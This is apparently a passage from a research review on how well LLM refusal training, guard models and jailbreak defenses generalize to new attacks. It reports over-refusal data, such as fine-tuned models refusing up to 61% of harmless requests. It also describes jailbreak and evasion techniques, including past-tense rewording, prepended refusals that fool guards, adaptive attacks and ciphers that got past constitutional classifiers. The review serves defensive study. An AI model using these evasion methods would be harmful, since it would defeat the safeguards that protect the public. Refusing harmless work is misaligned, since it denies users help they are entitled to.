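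Refusal training seems to generalize less well from chat to agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) cites results from AgentHarm, a collection of harmful tasks for agents, in which GPT-4o mini refused only 1% to 22% of the time. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, the same model gave harmful answers to just 1% of direct requests in chat.

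The two sets of requests are different, so the gap can't all be attributed to the tools. A proper test would give one model the same harmful goals both as questions and as tasks. GPT-4o mini also dates from 2024. This comparison is weaker evidence than the studies of tense.

### Stock refusals and surface cues

One proposed explanation for these failures is that refusal training changes only the beginning of an answer. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes work by Qi and colleagues, who called this shallow safety alignment and found that the effect of safety training is concentrated in the first few tokens. A short refusal at the start of an answer can redirect everything that follows. By the same logic, little is left to stop an answer that begins without a refusal. This would explain why Wei and colleagues' instruction about how to begin the answer worked.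 It explains less about why past-tense requests worked, since the model chose the opening words itself and still did not refuse.

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) examines what models learn when the training answers are stock refusals. Half of the replies that Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave to 1,000 harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information". For harmless instructions, the most common opening appeared in about 1% of replies.

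They then fine-tuned one model to answer every harmful instruction with the same refusal, and another to answer with the same unrelated sentence. Both models learned their sentence within about 100 training steps and produced it almost perfectly on harmful instructions they had not seen. The refusal model would therefore have done well on an ordinary held-out test, although it had learned its refusal in much the same way as the other model learned an arbitrary sentence.

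Stock refusals also wore off when training continued on other data. Zhang and colleagues compared them with answers that explain what is wrong with the particular request. In one experiment, Mistral-7B trained on stock refusals gave harmful answers to 24% of test requests, and to 87% after the further training. With explanatory answers, the figures were 11% and 70%. The explanations helped, but most of the protection was still lost. The experiment changed the model rather than the wording of the requests, so it is only indirect evidence of how well refusals carry over to new wording.

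Feng and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of models judging harm by a surface cue. They studied guard models, which are filters that label a chatbot's answers harmful or harmless. WildGuardMix, a dataset used to train such models, contains 10,651 refusals among its answers to harmful prompts, and all of them are labeled "harmless". A guard model could therefore learn to treat any answer containing an apology as safe.

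To test this, the researchers added a one-sentence refusal to the start of harmful answers and left the rest unchanged. WildGuard-7B, a guard trained on that dataset, caught 67% of the original harmful answers. Adding the refusal changed its verdict to harmless for 38% of all the harmful answers, more than half of those it had caught. Three control sentences that were not refusals together changed the verdict for less than 1%.

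Two guards trained on data derived from Aegis2, a dataset with more varied safe answers, changed their verdicts only about 5% of the time, close to their rates with the control sentences. These guards differ from WildGuard-7B in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that variety in the training data made the difference. The comparison is consistent with the image results, where increasing the variety of training images helped more than increasing their number.

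The same researchers also weakened the shortcut without retraining, by suppressing a small set of internal components associated with it in seven guards. The average rate of changed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the guards remained about as good at recognizing real refusals. Although the researchers developed the correction using refusals at the start of the answer, it also worked when the refusal appeared in the middle or at the end.

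The evidence that chatbots rely on surface cues in requests is less direct. In the past-tense study, the attack succeeded almost every time on requests about hacking and fraud, but less often on harassment and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in those categories contain more conspicuous words, which often trigger a refusal whatever the tense. If they are right, some of the refusals depended on vocabulary too.

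### Over-refusal

A model that relies on conspicuous words will also refuse harmless requests that contain them. Wei and colleagues saw a similar effect with Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. Every role-play jailbreak failed, but the training seems to have taught Claude to avoid the format, since Claude also refused a harmless request presented as role-play, and at least one of the other jailbreak techniques worked for each of the 32 harmful requests.

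Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this side effect when they tried to fix the past-tense weakness. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on 50 others. They also mixed in ordinary conversations, varying the amount between runs. They measured over-refusal with 100 harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones.

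| Share of refusals in the fine-tuning data | Past-tense attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The fix worked on requests outside the fine-tuning data, so the model had not just memorized the examples. But the versions that blocked nearly every past-tense attack also refused between a fifth and three-fifths of the harmless requests. The middle column alone gives no reason to choose 5% over 30%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that more data would improve the trade-off.

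Over-refusal in chatbots corresponds to excessive invariance in image networks, which ignore changes that should alter their answer. When a harmless purpose replaces a harmful one, the model should answer instead of refusing, but a model that reacts to the topic or format refuses both requests. When a model answers a harmful request because it was reworded in the past tense, it has usually made the opposite error of changing its response when it should not. Training on more refusals reduces that error but can increase over-refusal, just as training with large perturbation limits increased excessive invariance on handwritten digits.

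A change in a model's refusal rate can reflect a different choice about which requests to refuse, without any change in how well the model recognizes harm. According to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the Gemini 2.0 models were substantially safer than their predecessors but refused a wide variety of harmless requests. Google then trained Gemini 2.5 to refuse fewer of them. Some of its automated safety scores got worse, but a manual review found that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or minor violations, mostly in sexual or hateful content for creative writing.

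### Models that reason about a written policy

The strongest reply to these findings is that they describe an early training method. A model can learn the rules behind refusals, rather than copy the refusals themselves, and apply those rules to wordings it has never seen. Deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method for reasoning models, is based on this idea. Developers train the model on examples in which it considers a request under a written safety policy before answering, then reward final answers that comply with the policy.

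OpenAI trained the reasoning of its o1 models on its usage policies, but the first results on the past tense were disappointing. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's attack succeeded for 78% of the requests on o1-preview, compared with 88% on GPT-4o. With Llama-3 70B as the judge, the rates were 50% and 65%. The o1 models often gave less specific answers, which a yes-or-no judgment of success does not capture. The filter that OpenAI put in front of these models had the same weakness as the training, blocking 78% of the direct requests on average but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

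Later evidence is more favorable. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, the reasoning models from both companies were generally much harder to jailbreak than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, a security comparison of 15 models, includes a more direct test, in which xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast went through the same evaluation with its reasoning mode on and off. The success rate of attacks spread over several messages was almost 45 percentage points lower with reasoning on.

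Reasoning does not always help. When OpenAI tested whether users could talk a model acting as a math tutor into giving away an answer, the Claude models did better with reasoning turned off. The Grok result shows the effect of reasoning before answering, which is different from the effect of training on a written policy.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* that training on safe answers can leave a model unable to tell why they are safe. They asked models, before and after such training, to judge whether given answers broke a safety policy. An 8-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 gave fewer harmful answers after the training but became worse at judging answers. A related 7-billion-parameter model stayed close to chance at judging them.

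They instead train the model only to judge answers. The model first answers harmful and harmless prompts as it normally would. A stronger model then explains whether each answer breaks the policy, and the first model learns to produce these explanations and verdicts. Training on about 6,000 examples, none of which asked the model to produce a refusal, made its own answers safer. It also protected the model better against unfamiliar jailbreaks than training on safe answers did.

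This is good evidence that the choice of training task affects how well refusals generalize, since the models improved at something they were not directly trained to do. But the models are small, and the unfamiliar cases were jailbreaks rather than ordinary rewordings.

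## Jailbreak defenses trained on known attacks

Few of the rewordings discussed so far were written to defeat a particular defense. A determined attacker will target a particular defense, and developers have several defenses meant to withstand such attackers. According to step 3 of the argument, developers both build and test these defenses against a narrow set of cases. Those two claims need separate checks, because developers can train a defense without any jailbreaks and still test it against only a few kinds of attack.

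### What the defenses train on

The simplest defense is to fine-tune a model on known jailbreaks, each paired with a refusal, along with ordinary conversations. Adversarial training goes further by generating new attacks during training. R2D2, the model that complied with nearly every past-tense request, was trained this way against automatically optimized strings of text.

Circuit breakers aim at the harmful answer instead of the attack. As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which represent what the text is about. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, collected harmful answers and trained the model so that its activations on them no longer resemble the original ones. If r stands for the original model's activations on a harmful answer and r′ for those of the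 model in training, the training minimizes

max(0, cos(r, r′))

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A second term keeps the activations on harmless text close to what they were. When the trained model starts to write something harmful, it should lose the thread and produce a refusal or nonsense, whatever attack got it started.

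Latent adversarial training applies the Lp ball to a model's activations instead of its input. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) adds a perturbation to the activations at several layers and limits its Euclidean norm. A search finds the perturbation that makes a harmful answer most likely, and training then adjusts the weights so the model refuses anyway. This is the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues with activations in place of pixels. Unlike text, activations vary continuously, so the search can take small steps. Activations also represent a request more abstractly than its words do, so the hope is that one perturbation can stand in for many wordings.

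Consistency training uses pairs of prompts, one with a plain harmful request that the model refuses and one with the same request in disguise. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compare two versions. The output version trains the model to answer the disguised request as it answered the plain one. The activation version minimizes the average of

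‖h(disguised) − h₀(plain)‖²

where h is the activations of the model in training and h₀ those of the model before training. It compares them only over the stretch of text at the end that both prompts share. Nobody has to write refusals for either version, but the model must already handle the plain request well, and someone has to supply the disguises.

The first half of step 3 therefore fits fine-tuning and consistency training, which depend on a collection of known disguises, better than it fits circuit breakers and latent adversarial training. Developers using those last two methods don't need such a collection, but they still choose which kinds of harm to cover. When Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers on one category of harm at a time, protection in other categories depended largely on how similar they were to the one used in training. Training on a broad category, such as illegal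 activities, carried over better than training on cybercrime.

### Training against one attack and testing with another

R2D2 is the closest parallel to the image networks tested against unforeseen attacks. Zou and colleagues compared it with two other versions of the small open model Mistral-7B, one with ordinary refusal training and one with circuit breakers. The table gives attack success rates on requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests and attacks.

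| Attack | Refusal training | R2D2 | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized strings (R2D2's training attack) | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 77.4% | 14.2% | 6.8% |
| Automated rewriting (PAIR) | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| Automated rewriting (TAP-Transfer) | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% |
| Attacker supplies the start of the answer | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| Average of nine attacks and plain requests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |

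A developer who tested only with optimized strings would have preferred R2D2 to circuit breakers, even though R2D2's average failure rate was three times as high. R2D2 also scored 6.0 on a test of conversation quality, compared with 7.6 for the refusal-trained model. Training against optimized strings gave R2D2 some protection against other attacks, most clearly jailbreaks written by people, but almost none against PAIR. R2D2 and the refusal-trained model also differ in other parts of their training, so the differences between them in the table may not be due only to training against optimized strings.

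*Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provides a before-and-after comparison for a single forbidden topic. The researchers tried only to stop models from helping someone make a bomb, reasoning that this should be easier than blocking every kind of harm. They fine-tuned three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo on data with different shares of jailbreaks, drawn from 3,725 known attempts covering many kinds of harm.

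The training appeared to stop PAIR completely. The attack had produced 338 answers from the original model that the researchers' classifier flagged as harmful, but only one from the three fine-tuned versions combined, and that one was a false positive. The classifier was stricter than the human judges, who counted only detailed, usable instructions as harmful, so the original model had fewer than 338 real failures. Wang, Hughes and colleagues were not surprised by the improvement, because PAIR's prompts resemble the jailbreaks in the training data.

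Two other attacks gave different results.

| Share of jailbreaks in the fine-tuning data | Success of a handwritten prompt | Success of optimized strings |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 100% | 100% |
| 11% | 10% | 97% |
| 15% | 50% | 51% |
| 16% | 60% | 0% |

Before the training, the handwritten prompt worked every time. The training clearly helped, but no version blocked the prompt completely. The version that did best against it did worst against the optimized strings, though this reversal may be due to chance, since the figures for the handwritten prompt seem to rest on about ten answers per model. The prompt may also have differed from the training jailbreaks in subject as well as wording. If so, part of the failure was in recognizing the forbidden content rather than the jailbreak that disguised it.

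Multi-turn conversations are another kind of attack that defenses often aren't trained on. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced testers each had up to 30 minutes to get harmful answers from defended models through a chat window. On three openly available models, including one with circuit breakers and one with latent adversarial training, their success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. About 92% of their successes took more than one message.

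The testers did even better against Cygnet, a model that combines circuit breakers with related methods. They succeeded on 70.4% of requests, whereas Zou and colleagues had measured 0% for every attack that used ordinary text. Cygnet was harder to break than plain circuit breakers with automated attacks, but easier for people. Li, Han and colleagues warn against comparing the human and automated rates too closely, since up to three people could try each request, each over a whole conversation. Zou and colleagues had limited their claim to single exchanges, so it mostly doesn't cover the human results, but the threat model of any public chatbot includes attacks like these.

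### Attackers who adapt to the defense

A static test uses a fixed list of known attacks. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or tunes the attack for a particular defense, often revising it after each attempt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection with adaptive attacks. For each defense, they picked the method they thought most likely to work, from a set that included automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers.

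Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks against 12 defenses, most of which had originally been reported to hold attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For MetaSecAlign, a model fine-tuned to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% in a static test to 96%. In Zou and colleagues' tests, attacks on Llama-3 8B with circuit breakers succeeded 3.8% of the time on average, but Nasr and colleagues reached 100% against circuit breakers on requests from HarmBench. A filter called PIGuard held up somewhat better, with attacks succeeding 71% of the time.

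They also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. Together, the participants broke 100% of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search broke 69%. A scenario counted as broken if any one participant succeeded, so the 100% isn't the success rate of a typical participant.

These figures measure whether a determined attacker can get through, not how often misuse succeeds. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a large amount of computing power, and the search against filters had access to the filter's confidence score for each decision. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

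Studies with smaller budgets find smaller gaps between static and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defenses on a small Qwen model. Across the defenses, the best attack's success rate averaged 21.7% in static tests and 41.8% in adaptive ones. On a Llama model, the rate rose by 11.5 percentage points. Some of the gap may come from the choice of cases, because the static tests used 420 cases and the adaptive ones only 40, which the researchers chose because they were vulnerable. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), a guard that had reduced a fixed attack's success rate almost to zero failed in about one in three episodes once the attacker adapted.

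Static tests can also rank defenses in the wrong order. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) used both versions of consistency training to defend OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b against prompt injection. In one static test, attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time against the output version and 29.6% against the activation version. The researchers then trained an attacker against each defended model, using a different set of tasks. These attackers succeeded 57.4% of the time against the output version and 37.0% against the activation version.

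### Poor transfer and weak testing

A defense may collapse under adaptive attack for either of two reasons. It may work against attacks like those it was trained on but transfer poorly to another family of attacks. Or it may never have worked well even against the kind of attack used in its own evaluation, because the testers' version of that attack was too weak to expose the weakness.

*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) gives an example of weak testing. Among other attacks, Zou and colleagues had tested their circuit breaker defense against one that alters the numbers representing the input words inside the model, which only someone with a copy of the model can do. They reported that it succeeded 9.6% of the time on Llama-3 8B and called it unrealistically strong. Schwinn made a few simple changes to an attack of this kind and reached 100%. The defense's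 robustness did not have to transfer to a new kind of attack to pass this test, since its developers had already tested it against the same kind and believed it robust.

Only poor transfer resembles the image results in step 1. Weak testing is a separate problem that would mislead a developer about any defense, however it was trained. The 18 overrated image defenses that Gilmer and colleagues counted failed at the task they were built for, and their failure did not involve ordinary photographs.

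Nasr and colleagues compare their results with the image research. They write that training on a fixed set of weak or precomputed perturbations fails quickly, and that training gives meaningful robustness only if it keeps optimizing the attack, and then only to attacks of that kind. The parallel is fair, but it mostly concerns harder searches of the Lp ball, while Step 1 concerns new photographs, which no search of the ball would find.

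Their results also don't isolate narrow training as the cause. Spotlighting marks off part of the prompt so that the model can distinguish trusted from untrusted text. It has no training attacks to overfit to, yet adaptive attacks succeeded against it more than 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues list circuit breakers among the defenses trained on existing attacks, but Zou and colleagues describe the training data for circuit breakers as harmful answers. A narrow list of jailbreaks therefore doesn't explain well why circuit breakers failed 100% of the time, though a narrow range of harmful answers might be part of the reason.

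The better evidence of poor transfer comes from comparing several attacks on one defense, as in the R2D2 table and the single-topic study. He, Wang and colleagues argue that adversarial training can be narrow even when the training attacks are strong, because an attacker rewarded only for success tends to repeat whatever works. Thousands of generated attacks may therefore contain only a few ideas. Their defense rewards the training attacker for variety and teaches the model to check whether each action serves the user's task. Six adaptive attacks each succeeded less than 10% of the time against it, with averages of 2.9% and 3.8% on the two models tested. Because the defense combines both changes, these figures alone don't show how much the variety contributed.

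### Defenses that carried over to new attacks

Latent adversarial training fits the analogy poorly, because it trains against norm-bounded perturbations and still helps against attacks that look nothing like them. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B to refuse, with and without perturbations to its internal activations and input embeddings. Adding the perturbations cut PAIR's success rate from 14.3% to 3.3%, and that of attacks that supply the start of the answer from 13.5% to 6.8%. Training included neither attack. The model's score on a general knowledge test also fell, from 63.9% to 61.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues still found jailbreaks by hand, and human testers later broke a model with this kind of training much more often than automated attacks did.

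The choice of training attacks made little difference in *AttentionSwitch* (2026), which describes a defense that adjusts selected parts of the network. The defense rejected 96.6% of attacks on average when trained on three kinds of harmful prompt, and 96.4% when trained only on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks. Versions trained on a single kind of jailbreak did slightly better than either. All of them refused about 10% to 11% of the prompts in a test of over-refusal. This suggests that narrow training doesn't always produce a narrow defense, but the experiment did not vary how hard the attacker tried.

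Consistency training has the strongest results against attackers who try hard, but the early results are difficult to interpret. Irpan and colleagues used output training to cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. However, their test included both new jailbreaks and kinds used in training. The model also became more reluctant to help, answering 75.5% of harmless prompts that look harmful. After activation training it answered 88.3%, but many more jailbreaks still worked. The researchers expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would reduce the over-refusal.

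Shah, Brinkmann and Angell used only about 100 pairs of plain and disguised requests per model. They trained a separate attacker against each of five defended reasoning models. Attackers succeeded nearly every time against the undefended models, but almost never against three of the five after activation training. The same method was less dependable against prompt injection. On one of Google's Gemma models, static injections almost never worked after activation training, but a trained attacker got past the model both before and after it.

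A newer method corrects the model on what it actually writes. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026), the model in training answers the disguised request, and a frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request, scores each token of that answer. The score is

log P(token | disguised request, trained model) − log P(token | plain request, original model)

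with both probabilities also depending on the answer so far. Training pushes the average of this difference down, so the model stops writing things that the original would not have written in reply to the plain request. Attackers trained against each of three models succeeded on about 97% of new harmful requests without a defense and on about 1% or fewer with it.

This is good evidence that training on a small set of disguises can teach a model something more general, since the attackers were free to move away from the training disguises and were rewarded for doing so. But the style of attack was familiar, even though the requests were new. The training disguises came from PAIR, in which one model rewrites a request for another, and the trained attacker was also a model rewriting requests. That attacker was small and had a fixed number of training rounds. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues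 ran, people broke scenarios that a strong automated search had not, so a near-zero success rate for one automated attacker doesn't show how well the defense would do against people with time for a conversation.

### Patching after an attack appears

Developers can also accept that new jailbreaks will appear and try to block each one quickly. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael et al., 2024) tests this approach with six jailbreak strategies and three language models, each behind a filter that reads incoming prompts. Developers see one successful example of each strategy. Another language model then writes up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at different harmful requests, and the developers retrain the filter on these and ordinary user prompts.

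The retrained filter cut the success rate of the same strategies by a factor of more than 240. It cut the success rate of variants it had not seen, such as a request in a different code, by a factor of more than 15. Refusals of ordinary prompts rose only slightly. Much of the drop in success rates came from the imitations. With one example per strategy and no imitations, the average success rate over the original strategies and the variants was 12%, and with all the imitations it was about 1.3%.

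Peng and colleagues also tried a simpler patch, a list of text patterns to block. It cut the success rate of the original strategies by a factor of more than 15 but lost far more of its effect on the variants. How well a defense works on variants therefore depends on both which examples the developer has and how the developer uses them.

This is evidence against the complaint that training on known attacks protects only against copies of them. It is weaker evidence that the defense would stop an attacker who adapts to it. The researchers fixed the variants in advance, so nobody revised an attack after seeing how the new filter handled it. They acknowledge that attackers who learn how the patching works may design attacks around it. An attacker could also keep trying. With a success rate of 1.3%, 100 tries would give a 1 − 0.987¹⁰⁰ ≈ 73% chance of at least one success if the tries were independent,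 unless the developer noticed the failures and closed the account.

Patching shortens the time a successful attack keeps working. Suppose, using invented figures, that attackers find two new strategies a month and each produces 40 harmful answers a day until the developer blocks it. Blocking each strategy after 20 days allows 1,600 harmful answers a month, while blocking it after two days allows 160. For fraudulent emails, where the harm grows with the number sent, that is a tenfold improvement. But one answer might be enough to let someone build a biological weapon, and a later patch can't undo the harm. Peng and colleagues make the same distinction, and expect rapid response to work best when each failure does little harm or when misuse takes a long series of exchanges.

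The developer also has to find out about the attack. Peng and colleagues assume that a review can detect harmful answers after users have received them. That is plausible for a jailbreak that circulates online, but less so for one that an attacker uses once and keeps secret. And developers can't patch model weights that people have already downloaded.

Rapid response is consistent with the conclusion that a defense's success against known attacks is weak evidence that it will stop new ones. Peng and colleagues proposed it because earlier defenses kept failing, some within hours of release, and they did not want safety to depend on the next defense working.

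## Safeguards defined by the content they must block

Developers can also define a safeguard by the subject it must block. A filter against help with chemical weapons is narrow, because it ignores fraud and harassment, but it is supposed to block that help however someone asks for it. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are the best-documented filters of this kind. They are the strongest counterexample to the argument from image models, because people have spent thousands of hours attacking them and rarely succeeded.

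### From written rules to filters

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) aims to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most harmful questions in a domain. Someone without scientific training who wanted to make a chemical weapon would need help with many steps and could not check the answers, so a jailbreak that works only once would be of little use.

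They build the filters in four steps:

1. The developers write a constitution, a list in ordinary language of the content to block and the content to allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked content includes how to acquire or purify restricted chemicals. The allowed content includes high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals.
2. A language model with no training in refusal writes prompts on every item in the list, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
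3. The developers vary this material by having it translated, paraphrased and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks from descriptions of known techniques.
4. They fine-tune two language models on the results, together with a large pool of harmless text. One model judges prompts and the other judges answers.

The answer filter works while the main model is writing. After each token, it estimates from the text so far how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Each training example has one label y, which is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Training mainly minimizes

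sum over t of ℓ(y, pₜ)

where pₜ is the estimate after t tokens and ℓ is a penalty that grows as pₜ moves away from y.

The filters learn from known jailbreaks in the third step, but the labels come from the constitution, and the disguises only add variety. Sharma and colleagues make one exception by also training the prompt filter to block attempts to set up a code that would make the answer unintelligible without the prompt, which is a rule about the form of an attack.

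### The 2025 tests

Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype safeguard on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and invited 405 people to try. According to Anthropic's post on the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people actively took part over two months. They spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

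Participants extracted some harmful information, but none got all ten questions answered with even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. None got more than six answered at close to that model's full level of detail. One report looked like a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the researchers trained a second version with a constitution for chemical weapons. They tested it on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, including kinds left out of its training. The filters cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Running them added 23.7% to the computation needed to produce answers. The refusal rate on real users' conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 sampled, which is too few to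 rule out chance.

In these two tests, people attacked the version that refused too much, while the practical version faced a static test. In a one-week public demonstration in February 2025, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The filters held for five days. Over the last two, four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a strategy that Anthropic judged to be borderline universal. The most successful strategies included ciphers, role-play and replacing suspicious words with harmless ones.

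Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack because an automated grader told participants whether their answers were detailed enough, and because Anthropic did not update the filters during the week. But a well-funded group could keep trying for much longer than a week.

The filters look much stronger than the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke with adaptive attacks, but a successful attack on the filters was also defined much more strictly. Attackers needed one strategy that produced detailed answers to every question, whereas a typical jailbreak test counts each harmful answer as a success.

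### Judging each reply together with its prompt

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses found in further testing of this design. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through harmless-looking text and have the model put it back together. An attacker could also have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a filter that saw only the answer. Both attacks exploited the use of separate filters for the prompt and the answer.

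Such disguises also made the model's help worse. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly normally, but 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues found little reassurance in this, because the loss varied so much that attackers could probably find a disguise with a smaller one.

Their remedy was an exchange classifier, a single filter that reads the answer alongside the prompt as the model writes. It costs more to run, so they then put a cheaper classifier in front of it. The cheap one reads everything and passes about a tenth of the traffic to the expensive one. It can afford to be suspicious, since a false alarm at this stage leads only to a second look. The final system replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe, which computes

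pₜ = σ(w · aₜ + b)

Here aₜ is the list of the main model's activations at token t, w and b are learned numbers, and σ converts the result to a probability. The main model has already calculated the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe and 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

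Training a probe to judge unfinished text is difficult because each label describes a whole exchange. A harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would penalize the probe for calling them harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. They also average its scores over 16 tokens during training so that a single odd token can't mark a whole answer as harmful.

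When the probe's score is high enough, which happens for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate classifier also scores the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

The table compares the versions, with compute shown relative to the first row. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

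| System | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer filters | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cost clearly fell, but the improvement in security is less certain because the vulnerability counts are so small. If the exchange classifier were as easy to break as the separate filters, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that it had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities found across both. The equivalent chance for the final system, which had one vulnerability to the first system's 13, is about 15%. Both calculations assume that attempts are independent. The bounty's rules and questions also changed between rounds.

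The time attackers needed supports the same conclusion, though again with few cases. Testers found four universal jailbreaks for the separate filters, after an average of 27 hours each, and one for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none for the final system in more than 1,700 hours of combined effort.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. Most of that drop did not come from the new design, since a system with the old design had already reached 0.073%. The refusal rate is also an average over all traffic, which makes it a poor measure of the effect on the people most affected. These are probably people who work with pathogens or toxic chemicals, since most users never ask about them. In one comparison, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless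 scientific requests than separate classifiers did.

### Later breaks

Testers in the bounty program found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version in more than half a million attempts, but experts outside the program found one with substantial effort and automated tools. Testers have also found no universal jailbreak for the final system, in about a third as many attempts.

In February 2026, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, which describes what they believe is the first fully automated attack to produce universal jailbreaks against constitutional classifiers. The attack also got past the prompt filter on OpenAI's GPT-5. The attacker only needs to know whether the filter flagged each attempt, and doesn't need access to its scores or internal workings.

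*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026) tested this attack on the three Claude models that Anthropic protected with constitutional classifiers at the time, including Sonnet 4.5, the model that Cunningham and colleagues' final system guards. On 25 harmful biology prompts, the attack got past the latest deployed classifier 92% to 100% of the time. The models lost less than 5% of their capability, so attackers had found the kind of disguise that Cunningham and colleagues feared.

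This is a serious break, though the figures are for the classifier alone. An attack that uses flags as feedback has to be flagged many times, and an operator can watch for that. Anthropic had suggested in 2025 that it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the filters and update the filters when it found a weakness. Such monitoring would make the attack harder from one account, but an attacker with many accounts might avoid notice.

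Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers still regularly find new ones and have no safe and reliable way to report them.

### Subjects outside the list

A filter for chemical weapons content does not block most other harmful content. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours to develop, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. The UK AI Security Institute, where Davies works, had broken every system it tested. A single model can therefore be much harder to misuse for one purpose than for another.

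The boundary also takes judgment to draw, especially in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers use many of the same techniques. Anthropic has published the categories that its cybersecurity classifiers use for Claude Fable 5:

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, even for authorized testing | Block, until Anthropic can verify who is asking |
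| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow much of it, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Fixing known vulnerabilities in code | Allow |

These classifiers do not cover fraud without a cybersecurity element, cheating in games or several other activities, though separate classifiers cover some of these.

Anthropic deliberately blocks part of the third category and some of the fourth. It sets the threshold so that a request must look clearly safe to get through, and it made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wider margin gives some protection against disguises the developers did not foresee, because a disguised request that still looks doubtful is blocked. It also means that more requests from security professionals are refused.

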